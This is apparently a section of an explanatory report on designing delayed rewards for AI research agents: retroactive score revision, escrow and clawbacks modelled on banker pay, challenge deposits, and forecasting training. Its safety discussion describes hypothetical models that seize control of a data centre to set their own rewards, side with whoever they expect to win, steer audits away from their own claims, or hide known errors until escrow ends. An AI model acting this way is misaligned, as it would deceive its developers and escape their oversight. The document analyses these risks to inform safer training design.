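Someone also has to link each claim to its later outcome, and the link is rarely one to one. One sign error invalidated three of OpenAI's papers, only the claim of novelty failed in the Erdős case, and some retractions are unrelated to the result. The record therefore needs a reason for each change and a way to restore a reward after a mistaken retraction.

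The hardest part is that the model has changed by the time the evidence arrives. Training programs usually correct for this by multiplying the update by the ratio of the answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the old model that wrote it. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each token, the short pieces of text that language models write in. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% less likely, the whole answer is about 23,000 times less likely, and the update has almost no effect. That is reasonable for the exact answer, which the model would hardly ever write again. But the habit behind it may survive in other answers, which the update won't correct.

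The developer could instead go back to an old copy of the model and retrain it with the corrected scores. In the simplified model of training used earlier, ten rounds of rewarding every pass raised the quick method's share from 50% to over 99%. Restarting from the 50% point and rewarding only lasting claims for ten rounds would reduce the share to about 3%, while ten such rounds applied to the current model would leave it at about 83%. Going back is more thorough, but the developer would lose everything else the model had learned since, or would have to repeat that training.

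### Correcting the judge instead of the agent

If a learned program, called a reward model, does the scoring, the developer can correct that model and leave the old episodes unchanged. The model could train on past claims now known to have held up or collapsed, then score new work immediately. The developer doesn't need the old agent's token probabilities, and a single collapse can affect the score of every similar claim from then on.

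However, the reward model can only use what is visible at verification time. If claims that collapsed tended to come from agents that had tried forty analyses and reported one, the reward model can learn to mark down that pattern, which strengthens a weak verifier. This helps an early verifier less, because a sound drug study and one that is misleading by chance may look the same until the next trial. The best available score is then the average for studies of that kind.

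Correcting the reward model also carries over any bias in the record of collapses. If readers check famous claims more than obscure ones, as in the earlier illustration, the reward model would learn to score claims lower just for being famous. An agent trained against the corrected model may also find claims that the model wrongly predicts will last. Editing the agent's own rewards avoids this last problem, because the edit depends on what happened to the claim and not on a prediction.

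A developer could do both, using the corrected reward model for the first guess and actual outcomes for the edits.

### Claims that have not collapsed yet

A claim that has stood for six months may be sound, or it may still collapse. Olivier Chapelle (2014) dealt with the same kind of problem in *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising*. An advertiser wants to predict which clicks lead to a purchase, but the purchase can come up to a month after the click. Counting every click without a purchase yet as a failure makes recent clicks look worse than they are, and waiting a month means working with old data.

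Chapelle's solution was to estimate two things together. One is p, the chance that a purchase ever comes. The other is λ, the rate at which those purchases arrive, so that the average delay is 1/λ. Both can depend on features of the click. The probabilities of the two kinds of record are:

purchase seen after time d: p × λ × e^(−λd)

nothing seen after time t: (1 − p) + p × e^(−λt)

The second line adds the chance that no purchase will ever come to the chance that one is coming but has not yet arrived. Training chooses the values of p and λ that make the whole record most probable. A ten-minute-old click without a purchase then has almost no influence on p, while a month-old one counts nearly as a failure. For a click with no purchase so far, the chance that one is still to come is:

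p × e^(−λt) / (1 − p + p × e^(−λt))

For research claims, the delayed event is a collapse instead of a purchase. Suppose that collapses take 2.5 years on average and that, as before, 60% of the quick method's accepted claims and 5% of the careful method's eventually collapse. The chance that a claim still standing will collapse later is then:

| Years without a collapse | Quick method | Careful method |
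|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 3% |
| 2.5 | 36% | 2% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 3% | 0.1% |

The reward at each date is 1 minus the estimated chance that the claim will later collapse. A quick claim starts at 0.40, rises to 0.50 if it survives one year and 0.83 if it survives five, and drops to 0 if it collapses. If the estimates are right, revising the reward does not change its average. About 20% of quick claims collapse in the first year and go to 0, while the other 80% rise to 0.50, so the average stays at 0.40. The careful method therefore earns a higher average reward from the first day, and the revisions only separate the claims that last from those that collapse.

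As before, this works only if the developer can tell which method produced a claim. Otherwise, every claim that hasn't collapsed gets the same reward. That scales both methods' rewards by the same factor, so the 70% condition applies again.

Claims also differ from clicks because a collapse is recorded only if somebody checks the claim, whereas a shop records every purchase. Suppose 60% of a group of claims are wrong and people will ever expose only a tenth of those. The recorded collapse rate is 6%, so the model treats a claim that has stood for ten years as almost certainly sound, even though 57% of the claims that are never exposed are wrong. An agent rewarded this way has an incentive to make claims that nobody will test.

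Counting the tests a claim has survived, instead of the years since it was made, would help the developer judge whether it is true. If 60% of the claims in a group are wrong, and each serious test has an even chance of catching an error when there is one, a claim's chance of being wrong falls to 43% after it survives one test, 27% after two and 16% after three. An untested claim stays at 60%, however old it is. The developer would have to find out how often the tests catch errors, and tests that miss the same errors should not be counted as separate tests.

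### The safety objection

Revising rewards could also change what a model is trying to achieve. Cotra points out that if people may revise any reward at any later date, training selects for actions whose reward is high after all the edits. A model that understood this might accept a low score now for a good chance of a higher one later.

One benefit is that such a model has less reason to manipulate the person in front of it, because other people may audit the work more carefully later. But Cotra worries that the same model might take a series of poorly rewarded actions if they ended with it controlling the data centre and setting its own rewards. The commenter PeterMcCluskey observed that a model that typically cared about outcomes months away would be fairly close to what a major danger requires. Another commenter added that a model might worry about what other AI systems would do to its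 rewards if they took over without its help. Even a model that does only short tasks would then have a reason to think about the distant future and about who will control the record.

Revising the score later removes a possible safeguard, because training that responds only to the next hour doesn't directly push a model to plan beyond that hour. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might behave well in training in order to gain power later, separates the unit of work that developers choose to call an episode from the "incentivized episode", the period over which training can punish a model for ignoring consequences. A training run from January to July can have an incentivized episode of at most six months, because no update responds to anything later. By that definition, a one-hour task whose reward can be revised for three years can have an incentivized episode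 of three years.

The training method also affects whether an agent learns to act for rewards that come after its episode ends. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which an agent could take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Agents trained with a basic form of reinforcement learning, which updates the model's choices directly, learned to take the point. Agents trained with another method, Q-learning, sometimes learned to give the points away about 90% of the time, although they were supposed to ignore later rewards. A developer therefore can't tell from the label "one-hour episode" how far ahead training pushes a model to look. If the developer retroactively credited each day's agent with the next day's 10 points, even the basic method would directly reinforce giving.

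Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode also matters when choosing whether to correct the agent or the judge. The episode includes only consequences that happen before the update and affect it. A supervisor who predicts later consequences and gives the reward immediately does not lengthen the episode, even if the predictions are very good. A reward model trained on whether old claims held up is such a supervisor, so it keeps the agent's incentivized episode short. This is not completely safe, because Carlsmith notes that good enough predictions can still train a model to pursue long-term goals. But the agent can't increase its reward on the current task by interfering with what people later find out about that task.

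Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses using later measurements to get better work from models that mainly want to score well. It advises against making them the majority of a model's incentives, because the damage might be greater if the model found a way to game a long-term measurement, and because the model might become more responsive to offers from outsiders. Whoever ends up in power could easily reward AI systems for having helped, so a model that responds to distant rewards might act now for the side it expects to win. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that such a model might in practice behave like one with long-term ambitions of its own. Redwood Research calls this analysis speculative, and nobody has observed a model helping a side because it expects that side to win.

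A research agent could protect its rewards in a more ordinary way. If it helps choose which experiments to repeat, or maintains the database of failed claims, it could steer attention away from its own claims. A developer can prevent much of this by giving those jobs to people or systems with no stake in the claims.

### Long-term values without a desire for reward

A commenter called Not Relevant objected that Cotra's scenario assumes a model that values reward for its own sake. If training instead taught the model to value something that usually accompanies reward, such as not harming people, it would have no reason to seize the data centre and rewrite its scores.

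Cotra replied that the argument does not need that assumption, because training the model to avoid a mistake that people notice long after the action has the same effect as editing the reward. In Cotra's view, both push the model toward longer-term concerns of some kind, whether for the edited reward or for something that follows from it, such as the model's own continued use. Not Relevant accepted that models would learn to value longer-term things, but was not convinced that they would value anything other than a long-term version of making people happy.

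That leaves a narrower disagreement about what goals a model trained this way would develop. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes the model's thinking rather than telling it what is good and so giving it a goal. A commenter called cfoster0 suggests how this happens. When a model chooses an action, the reward hasn't arrived yet, but concrete features of the situation are already present, so training should tie the model's behavior to those features first. The point seems stronger for a reward edited years later. If claims from repeated experiments keep their reward and others lose it, the simplest thing for a model to learn may be to repeat experiments.

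TurnTrout, another commenter, draws an analogy with neuroscientists, who know that electrical stimulation of the brain can produce more reward than ordinary life but don't wire themselves up. *Scheming AIs* gives a reason to be careful with this analogy. It uses "slack" to mean how much room a training process leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. Many people could get much more pleasure than they do, but the brain's reward system doesn't push them hard to seek it. A long training run with constant pressure for higher scores might leave a model less slack.

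The mixed evidence on reward-seeking described earlier does not settle the matter, because none of the tests involved delayed revisions to the score. Until one does, it seems prudent to stop revising the score after a fixed time, base most of the reward on the first check, and use late evidence mainly to improve the judge. MONA, a training method discussed under long-horizon evaluation, goes further by keeping the agent's reward short-term.

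### People who receive their reward late

Human institutions have tried retroactive reward. Since 2021, Optimism, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, has paid for software and other shared resources after they have proved useful. The rationale is that people can agree more easily on what has been useful than on what will be. In the third funding round, which ended in January 2024, voters divided 30 million of the network's tokens among 501 projects.

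The voters faced more than 600 candidates, far more than anyone could study closely. In the next round, Optimism asked them to choose between measures of use instead of judging each project, and calculated the payments from their choices. This reduced the work, but it brought back the risk that people would raise the measure without being more useful. Hindsight gives a verifier more evidence, but the verifier still has to be good at judging it.

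Scientific prize committees wait much longer and still make both kinds of mistake. Johannes Fibiger received the 1926 Nobel Prize in medicine for work, first published in 1913, that seemed to show that a parasitic worm caused stomach cancer in rats. Later researchers found that it did not, but the Nobel committees don't take prizes back, so Fibiger's reward was final. Peyton Rous reported in 1911 that a virus could cause cancer in chickens, but he did not receive the prize until 1966.

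A prize can influence a scientist's work only if the scientist expects it beforehand, and few people plan their work around an award that may come 55 years later. Training on a late reward, however, changes a model whether or not the reward was anticipated. Retroactive reward could therefore work better on models than on people, and without the far-sighted reward-seeking that worries Cotra.

### True claims that fail the first check

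An early check can also give too little credit, as when reviewers reject a true claim. A scheme that only takes rewards back, or that only delays them for accepted claims, can't correct this. A retroactive reward can, because later evidence can raise the score as well as lower it.

Researchers who study citation patterns call a paper that goes unnoticed for years and then attracts many citations a "sleeping beauty". Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, examined more than 22 million papers from the previous hundred years and concluded that sleeping beauties are common. One was a 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, which did not attract widespread attention until 1994. Among the 15 most extreme cases, the delay was often 50 to 100 years.

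Searches of single fields have found very few sleeping beauties. One study of innovation research identified 8 among 52,373 papers, and Ho and Hartley found 3 among 303,255 in psychology. The counts depend on how long a paper must go unnoticed to qualify and how sharply its citations must then rise. They also measure attention rather than truth, and they leave out claims that reviewers rejected and nobody published.

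Some neglected work was ahead of its time. Biologists ignored Gregor Mendel's 1866 laws of inheritance for 34 years because they did not yet know enough about chromosomes and cell division to make sense of his ratios. A more diligent reviewer in 1866 would have had the same difficulty, so the check was early in the sense used here.

When the check wrongly rejects a research agent's claim, training makes the successful approach behind it rarer, because the claim scores 0 and gets a negative advantage. Developers also have little reason to keep a record of rejected claims. If they follow only the claims that passed, their later score revisions will correct false acceptances but never false rejections. The agent could then become more cautious than it should be, as Si and colleagues' model did.

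Developers could follow up on a random sample instead. Suppose 700 of 1,000 attempts fail the check, but 35 of those (5%) are correct. Retesting a random 70 of the 700 would find 3.5 of the correct ones on average. If each one found gets ten times the weight in the update, the total correction is right on average and needs only a tenth of the retests. Any single sample could be far off, so this works best with many claims. Random sampling would also reduce the bias toward famous claims, provided that selection doesn't depend on how much attention a claim has received.

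The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel doubts that such corrections could come soon enough for the most important ideas. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains models on tasks where a program can check the answer. In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, Patel argues that RLVR's success in mathematics and coding may not carry over to scientific theories, because the evidence for a theory can take decades or centuries to arrive and may favour the wrong theory in the meantime.

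When Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the Earth goes round the sun, his model was no simpler than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one and predicted the planets' positions less accurately. It explained why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, and it implied that Venus should show phases, which Galileo saw in 1610. But Tycho Brahe's system, in which the sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the sun, accounted for both. The observation needed to strictly rule out Brahe's system, a small yearly shift in the apparent positions of the stars, came in 1838. An agent rewarded for accuracy in 1543 would have learned to prefer Ptolemy's model, and the evidence for revising its reward would have arrived 295 years later.

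Later evidence can also be misleading for a time. In 1815, William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's is about 35.5, and better measurements made the mismatch clearer. Almost a century later, scientists realised that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37. Roughly three quarters are the lighter kind, which gives an average of 35.5. A developer who kept revising the reward for Prout's claim as evidence arrived would have lowered it for decades before raising it again.

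Patel does not conclude that science is hopeless in the meantime. Astronomers accepted that the Earth moves long before 1838, using judgement that nobody knows how to write down as a reward. The examples are also about grand theories, and most claims from research agents are narrower. People can find out within months or years whether a drug works or a program runs faster on next year's data, so retroactive reward can be based on the results.

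For the rest, Patel suggests keeping many research programmes alive, with some AI scientists stubbornly pursuing ideas that look unpromising. A reward for persistence would have to account for how often persistence fails. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where Urbain Le Verrier had predicted from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Similar reasoning about Mercury led them to look for a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist, and general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915.

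## Escrowed credit: holding reward back until a claim has survived

A retroactive reward reaches the agent at once, and the developer corrects it later. With escrowed credit, the developer sets the reward at the first check but releases it only if the claim survives a stated period. The developer could instead give the reward immediately and take it back if the claim collapses, which is called a clawback. The agent loses the same amount either way on paper, but in practice it is much easier to withhold money than to recover it from somebody who has spent it.

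The designer of such a scheme must decide how much reward to hold back and for how long, what counts as a collapse, who judges whether one has occurred, and whether the agent can lose more than the reward.

### How much to hold, and for how long

In the worked example, the careful method earned more only if people caught about 70% of collapses before the accounts closed. That condition can be turned into a holding period. Assume that people eventually expose every wrong claim, and that the lags are exponential, meaning that a wrong claim still standing is equally likely to fall in any given month, however old it is. If m is the median lag, the share exposed by time T is:

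d = 1 − 2^(−T/m)

This share passes 70% when T is about 1.75 times the median. To reach that point, the developer would have to hold the reward for about 2.7 years at Elsevier's median retraction lag and about 7.5 years at PLoS's.

These periods apply if the developer holds the whole reward. If the agent receives part of it at once, a collapse costs the agent only the part still held, so people must catch more of the collapses:

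| Share of reward held | Collapses people must catch | Period, in median lags | At Elsevier's median | At PLoS's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 1.75 | 2.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 90% | 78% | 2.2 | 3.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 80% | 88% | 3.0 | 4.6 years | 13.0 years |
| 70% or less | more than 100% | none is enough | none | none |

Holding back only part of the reward is even less effective if the agent is impatient. When the developer holds everything, the delay reduces the value of both methods' rewards in the same proportion, so the comparison doesn't change. When the developer holds only part, an agent that discounts the future by 10% a year gives less weight to that part than to the part it already has. If the developer held 80% at Elsevier's median lag, such an agent would prefer the quick method whatever the holding period.

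But many wrong claims never come to light. If people expose only half of them, d cannot rise above 0.5 and no holding period is long enough. The loss would then have to be more than 1.4 times the reward, because at exactly 1.4 the developer would have to wait forever. A loss of twice the reward brings the period back to 1.75 median lags. Escrow alone cannot impose a loss that large, because the developer can't withhold more than the reward. The agent would also have to put up a deposit or risk its other rewards.

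The exponential assumption is only roughly right. It implies that three quarters of retractions come within twice the median lag. PLoS reaches that share slightly sooner, but Elsevier takes 1,368 days instead of the predicted 1,116, so it could take as long as 3.7 years to reach 70%. Right-censoring probably makes the medians too short. An agent that knew the holding period might also learn to favour claims that tend to fail after it ends.

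### Deferred pay in banking

The most complete human evidence comes from banks. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, regulators concluded that bonuses paid before losses appeared had encouraged bankers to take too much risk. Many countries now require banks to hold back part of each large bonus for several years.

Britain relaxed its bonus deferral rules in October 2025. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) sets a minimum deferral of four years for "material risk takers", employees whose decisions could seriously affect the bank. The minimum for some senior managers had been seven years. Banks must hold back 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of the rest, so they now hold back £468,000 of a £1 million bonus, down from £600,000.

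The bank can reduce a payment it still holds, a step regulators call malus. It can also claw back money already paid, for at least seven years and in some cases ten. Senior bankers can now receive some of the held money after one year instead of three, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025). If a bank released the £468,000 in four equal yearly payments, it would hold only £117,000 during the fourth year.

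That year matters because, in the regulator's own analysis, 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking came to light within four years of the decision, but fewer than half within three. The match with the 70% condition is a coincidence. If the lags were exponential, about 60% would have surfaced within three years, so the formula would have made a three-year hold, which one respondent to the consultation had asked for, look better than it was. The analysis also can't include problems that nobody has found yet.

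Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, studied the effects of the pay code that Britain introduced in 2010. Their measures of systemic risk, the danger that one firm's trouble spreads through the financial system, rose afterwards for both banks and other companies, but less for UK banks. More UK bank chief executives also left without being forced out. The code changed several things at once, so these results can't be credited to deferral alone. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025), there is no empirical evidence that pay restrictions are either necessary or sufficient to curb bank risk.

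A laboratory experiment gives a cleaner comparison, though the sums were small. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2019), in *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*, asked people to choose investments for an imaginary bank and paid them real bonuses. One group's bonus was proportional to the return. Another group had the same bonus but lost it if the investment failed in the following period. This group chose high-risk investments less often than the first and showed no sign of working less hard.

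When the bonus also required a high return, both groups took more risk and no longer differed significantly. In a related experiment with 253 participants, Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that malus had a much weaker effect when pay depended on beating one's peers. Research agents face a similar contest when a search keeps only the highest scorers, so holding back the reward may do little if only record-breaking claims earn one.

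Banks also adjusted the rest of the pay package. In 2016, Britain raised the minimum deferral to five or seven years for some senior staff and left it unchanged for others. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) compared the two groups at six large banks. Total pay rose more for the staff with longer deferrals. Some banks had been deferring slightly more of their staff's pay than the law required, and this extra share nearly halved for the affected staff. Promotions could explain part of the rise in pay, since the data did not show who had changed jobs.

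### When compulsory deferral backfires

In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) explain why such adjustments can defeat the purpose of the rule. In their model, shareholders set the manager's pay, and they want more risk than is good for society because they expect the government to rescue a failing bank. A compulsory delay doesn't change what they want. It works like a tax on the manager's pay, and it makes the bank safer only if it raises the cost of careful management less than the cost of risky management.

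Suppose shareholders must offer a bonus of £400,000 to get careful management and £100,000 to get the riskier kind. If managers want 20% more to accept a long delay, careful management becomes £80,000 more expensive and risky management only £20,000 more. The shareholders may respond by asking for less care. In the model, a sufficiently long compulsory delay always has this effect.

A moderate delay reliably helps only if managers have attractive offers elsewhere. Those offers fix the total value of the pay the bank must provide, so it can't get more care just by raising the bonus. It has to tie the bonus to better evidence, which takes longer to arrive. Bonuses that encourage careful management would therefore be paid late anyway, and a modest minimum delay makes only riskier management more expensive for the bank. Without such offers, the effect depends on how quickly evidence of good management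 accumulates.

Adding a clawback to the bonus changes little in the model. Shareholders who have to delay a bonus already make it depend on the bank's survival, and they can move money into salary, which the clawback does not cover. Hoffmann and colleagues would rather require shareholders to put more of their own money into the bank, so that they bear more of its losses.

An earlier model by the same economists, in *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2015), is closer to research. A bank employee both wins deals and checks them. The bank sees the deals immediately, but the results of the checking emerge slowly. If the bank pays large bonuses up front for deals, a compulsory delay ties those bonuses to how the deals turn out, and checking improves. But if the bank already pays only on later results, more delay makes careful checking more expensive and can reduce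 it.

A developer that rewards research agents for every accepted claim resembles the bank with large up-front bonuses, so requiring it to delay rewards might help. But a developer that profits from early announcements also resembles the shareholders, and it could obey a rule about formal rewards while still favouring fast, striking results when choosing which agents to keep running.

### Collapses that never trigger a penalty

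Executive pay provides evidence on what happens when a formal event triggers the loss of a reward. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) explains that listed companies in the United States must recover bonuses that were too high because they were based on figures the company later corrected. Before that rule, many companies had their own policies, which applied only if the company formally restated its accounts because of a material error. If managers judged a correction too small to be material, it was called a revision and they kept their bonuses.

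Rachel Thompson, an accounting researcher, found that companies with clawback policies labelled 70.1% of their material errors as revisions, compared with 26.8% at companies without them. These figures come from a draft summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (2019). The draft classed 45% of all revisions as suspect, but the published version, Thompson (2023), *Reporting misstatements as revisions*, puts that share at 29%, so the gap between companies may have changed too. Companies that chose to adopt clawbacks may also have differed in other ways. The current US clawback rule covers both revisions and restatements.

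Research has the same loophole. If an agent lost its reward only when its paper was retracted, its developer would have a reason to press journals for a correction notice instead. It would be better for the agent to lose the reward when the claim itself fails, whatever the journal calls its notice, although people would then have to agree on what the claim was.

People with money at stake may also resist admitting the error. Pyzoha (2013), in *The Effects of Executive Compensation and Auditor Industry Specialization*, gave 60 finance executives a hypothetical case in which an auditor proposed a correction that would trigger a clawback. Executives were less willing to agree to the correction when their version of the case included more incentive pay, but an auditor who specialised in the industry reduced this resistance. CFO (2015) reported that, with weaker auditors, executives with high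 incentive pay were about 40% less likely to agree than those with low incentive pay.

An agent under escrow would have a similar motive to stay silent until the release date. Suppose it finds a flaw in its own claim, and there is a 30% chance that somebody else will find it before the release. Staying silent then earns the agent 70% of the reward on average, so the developer would have to let an agent that reports its own error keep more than 70%, which leaves little penalty for careless work. If the developer instead deducted twice the reward for an error that somebody else found, silence would earn only 40% on average, and letting the agent keep slightly more than that would be enough. Continuing the clawback for some years after the release, as Britain does for bankers, would reduce the benefit of waiting for the release date.

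Clawbacks can also replace one kind of bad behaviour with another. In *Substitution between real and accruals-based earnings management*, Chan, Chen and colleagues found that clawbacks reduced misstatements but led some companies to manage their profits through real transactions instead of accounting entries. A typical example is cutting useful spending just before the end of the year. A research agent that lost rewards for wrong claims might similarly start making claims too vague to refute.

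Companies seldom take pay back. Christensen, Gabrielsen and Peterson (2020), in *Where are the Clawbacks?*, found that it almost never happened between 2004 and 2019, despite thousands of restatements. The US rule does not seem to have changed this much. In the first half of 2026, 142 companies flagged the correction of an error and four disclosed recovering pay, according to Ervine (2026), in *Clawbacks*. Many errors don't affect anyone's bonus, so the share that should have led to recovery is unknown. Rarely enforcing a penalty lowers d, just as failing to discover errors does.

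### Who bears the loss

Several people usually contribute to a failure. In its guidance, the Prudential Regulation Authority tells banks to consider cutting the pay of those who knew about a problem, those who should have known, and senior staff who were indirectly responsible. The bank decides whose pay to cut, normally through the board committee that sets pay, and anyone under investigation must have a chance to respond. Banks should also freeze payments during an investigation. In the Giorcelli case, a six-year escrow would have ended during the journal's investigation, so a freeze would have been needed to keep holding back the credit.

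An AI-produced claim may depend on the agent, the developer's tools, a public dataset and the people who chose the question. A designer would also have to decide whether OpenAI's sign error counts as one failure or three. If the developer decided this alone, it would have a conflict of interest.

Funders have sometimes recovered money from institutions. In 2019, Duke University agreed to pay the US government $112.5 million to settle claims that it had used falsified data to win and keep research grants. The False Claims Act, under which the case was brought, lets the government seek three times its loss, so k can exceed 1. Joseph Thomas, the former employee who brought the case, received $33.75 million. The university paid for fabrication allegedly committed by an individual researcher. Such a penalty gives universities a reason to supervise their staff but does less to deter the researcher.

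A large loss can also discourage honest but risky work. An agent that reports nothing gains and loses nothing. If people catch every collapse and the agent loses k times the reward for each one, reporting a claim is worthwhile only when its chance of collapse is below 1/k. At k = 3, the agent does better to withhold any claim with more than a one-in-three chance of collapse. At k = 10, it does better to withhold even an important result that it is 85% sure of.

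Warwick Business School's *Study finds clawback could make banks too risk averse* describes a proposal to base clawbacks on how well bankers managed risk rather than on how their decisions turned out. In research, an agent would keep its reward if its records showed careful work and only new evidence had overturned the claim. It would lose the reward if the records showed that it ran forty analyses and reported one. This protects bold claims that were checked early and penalises careless ones that passed a weak check. But a developer able to judge the records that well could have done so before giving any reward, and waiting would mainly help it choose which records to read.

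### Deposits that a challenger can win

Thomas's payment gave an insider a reason to expose a problem. Staking creates a similar incentive for every claim. The agent posts a deposit, called a stake, and anyone who proves the claim wrong receives a reward from it.

Shi and Joo (2025), in *Horus*, propose a system of this kind for AI agents that hand work to one another:

1. Someone publishes a task, with the data and the rules for checking the result.
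2. Agents offer to do the work and put up deposits. The publisher chooses one of them, called the solver.
3. The solver submits a result with supporting evidence, and a challenge period begins.
4. Anyone can challenge the result by posting a deposit and presenting evidence of an error. If no valid challenge arrives in time, the solver gets its deposit back.
5. After a challenge, the network selects one or more verifiers to rule on it. If they find an error, the solver loses its deposit and the challenger earns a reward.
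6. The ruling can itself be challenged, and verifiers who ruled wrongly lose deposits of their own. The process ends when a result or ruling gets through a challenge period without further opposition.

Shi and Joo's main condition is that the solver's deposit, B, must be larger than the cost of a challenge, F, divided by the estimated probability of an error, P:

B > F / P

If a challenge costs $500 and 60% of similar claims are wrong, a deposit of more than $833 makes checking profitable on average. If only 5% are wrong, the deposit has to be more than $10,000. Reliable agents would therefore have to put up more money than unreliable ones to attract the same scrutiny.

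Shi and Joo conclude that correct work is a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. That seems too strong. If every solver were honest, P would be zero and no deposit would be large enough, so challengers would stop looking. A solver could then gain by cheating. Some cheating and some checking is a more likely result. Shi and Joo recognise part of this problem and suggest paying some challengers to investigate even when they expect no profit.

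The condition also leaves out the solver's gain from a false claim. A $1,000 deposit may make challenges profitable, but it will not deter an agent that would earn an extra $20,000 from a false claim. The designer still has to make k × d large enough, as in the worked example.

Staking can raise both the agent's loss from a collapse and the chance that someone finds the error early. If the developer holds back the whole reward and the agent adds a deposit of equal size, the agent stands to lose twice the reward. The prospect of winning the deposit should also lead more people to look for errors, and to do so sooner, whereas ordinary escrow does not change the amount of checking.

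The scheme works best for weak verifiers, because a challenger can find the error without waiting for new evidence. Shi and Joo assume that at least one participant can demonstrate any error at finite cost, and they restrict the system to tasks where this is practical, such as code changes and software audits. A claim about a drug is much harder to challenge. If a decisive trial cost $2 million and had an even chance of refuting the claim, the deposit would have to exceed $4 million, which only rich developers could afford.

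Horus is only a proposal, and Shi and Joo report no test or deployment. Deferred pay and clawback have been tried on a large scale with bankers and executives, but the studies described above found mixed results, and none of them involved AI agents.

### What escrow can mean for an AI

Withholding reward from a model in training only delays an update, because the model, unlike a banker with a bonus in escrow, owns nothing that could be taken away. The prospect of a later reward can't affect the model's current work unless the model already takes future rewards into account.

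Withholding part of the reward may not weaken the update. Suppose a developer using the group-based training from DeepSeek-R1 gives each passing answer 0.5 now and holds back the other 0.5. The group's mean and standard deviation both halve, so in the earlier group where 4 of 16 answers passed, each passing answer still gets an advantage of +1.73. The model learns as much from the unproven claims as it would if the full reward were given immediately.

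If the developer withholds the whole reward, the model learns nothing from those attempts until the reward is released, so the quick method doesn't spread in the meantime. But the developer must then deal with a model that has changed since it did the work, as with retroactive reward. It would also be a mistake to train on the failures immediately and withhold only the rewards for passes. The careful method fails the first check more often, so training would push the model away from careful work during the wait.

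Escrow makes more sense if the agent has something that lasts, such as a budget. A laboratory could give each of its agents an account of computing time and add ten hours for every accepted claim that survived the holding period. If people caught every collapse before that period ended, an agent using the careful method would earn 2,850 hours over 1,000 attempts, and one using the quick method would earn 2,000. This would work even if the agents didn't want computing time, because those with more of it would do more of the research.

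A lasting record of survived claims could work in the same way if it stayed with the right agent. Developers can copy a model, retrain it or replace it under a new name. A developer could retire an agent facing several losses and give its successor a clean record. Requiring a deposit from every new agent would limit this but would also keep out small developers. If a retrained model inherited its predecessor's record, it might receive trust that only the older model had earned.

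For most claims, it is therefore more natural to hold the developer accountable. A company keeps its money and reputation after it retires a model, and it chooses how to train the next one. A funder could pay a company part of a prize when its agent's drug candidate passes laboratory tests and the rest only after a successful trial. For mathematics, a much shorter hold would sometimes be enough. OpenAI found its sign error within a day of releasing the manuscripts, so waiting a week before counting the results as solved would have kept those three papers out of the total.

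## Long-horizon evaluation and ways to shorten the wait

Under escrow, the first check still decides which claims can earn a reward. Long-horizon evaluation instead scores the agent's work only on outcomes observed well after the agent has finished. The agent then has no early judgement to exploit, but a developer who started today might wait years for the first scores. The developer can avoid this wait by using questions about the past.

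### Training on events that have already happened

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a language model to forecast events in politics, economics and business. By the time of training, the outcome of every event was known, but the model had not read about it, because each event was settled after the model's original training text ended. Training went as follows:

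1. A program froze a collection of news articles at a past date and wrote a yes-or-no question about what would happen next.
2. The model saw only information from before that date. It reasoned about the question and gave a probability, p, that the event would happen. It did this four times per question.
3. A separate language model read later articles and determined whether the event had happened. It never saw the forecasts, and the team discarded questions it could not settle with high confidence.
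4. The training program scored the four forecasts and made the reasoning behind the better ones more likely.

The reward was the log score:

reward = ln(p) if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it did not

A forecast of 90% scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. Honest probabilities score highest on average. If 60% of a group of claims will collapse, a model that gives each one a 60% chance averages −0.67, and one that gives each a 90% chance averages −0.98.

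After training on 5,120 questions, the model answered 293 human-written questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happen.

| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
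|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.191 |

Training took the model from barely better than always answering 50% to better than a much larger model. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model helped only slightly (0.239), so the gain came mostly from learning rather than averaging out noise. The forecasts looked only days to several weeks ahead, so these results don't show that the method works for outcomes that take years.

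A developer could try to train a model in the same way to predict which old papers later collapsed. The model would read each paper as a reviewer first saw it and estimate the chance that its main claim would fail. It would be hard to find outcomes that aren't already in the model's training text. If that text ends in early 2025, papers published since then have had less than two years to collapse, so the new training examples would include only collapses that happened quickly.

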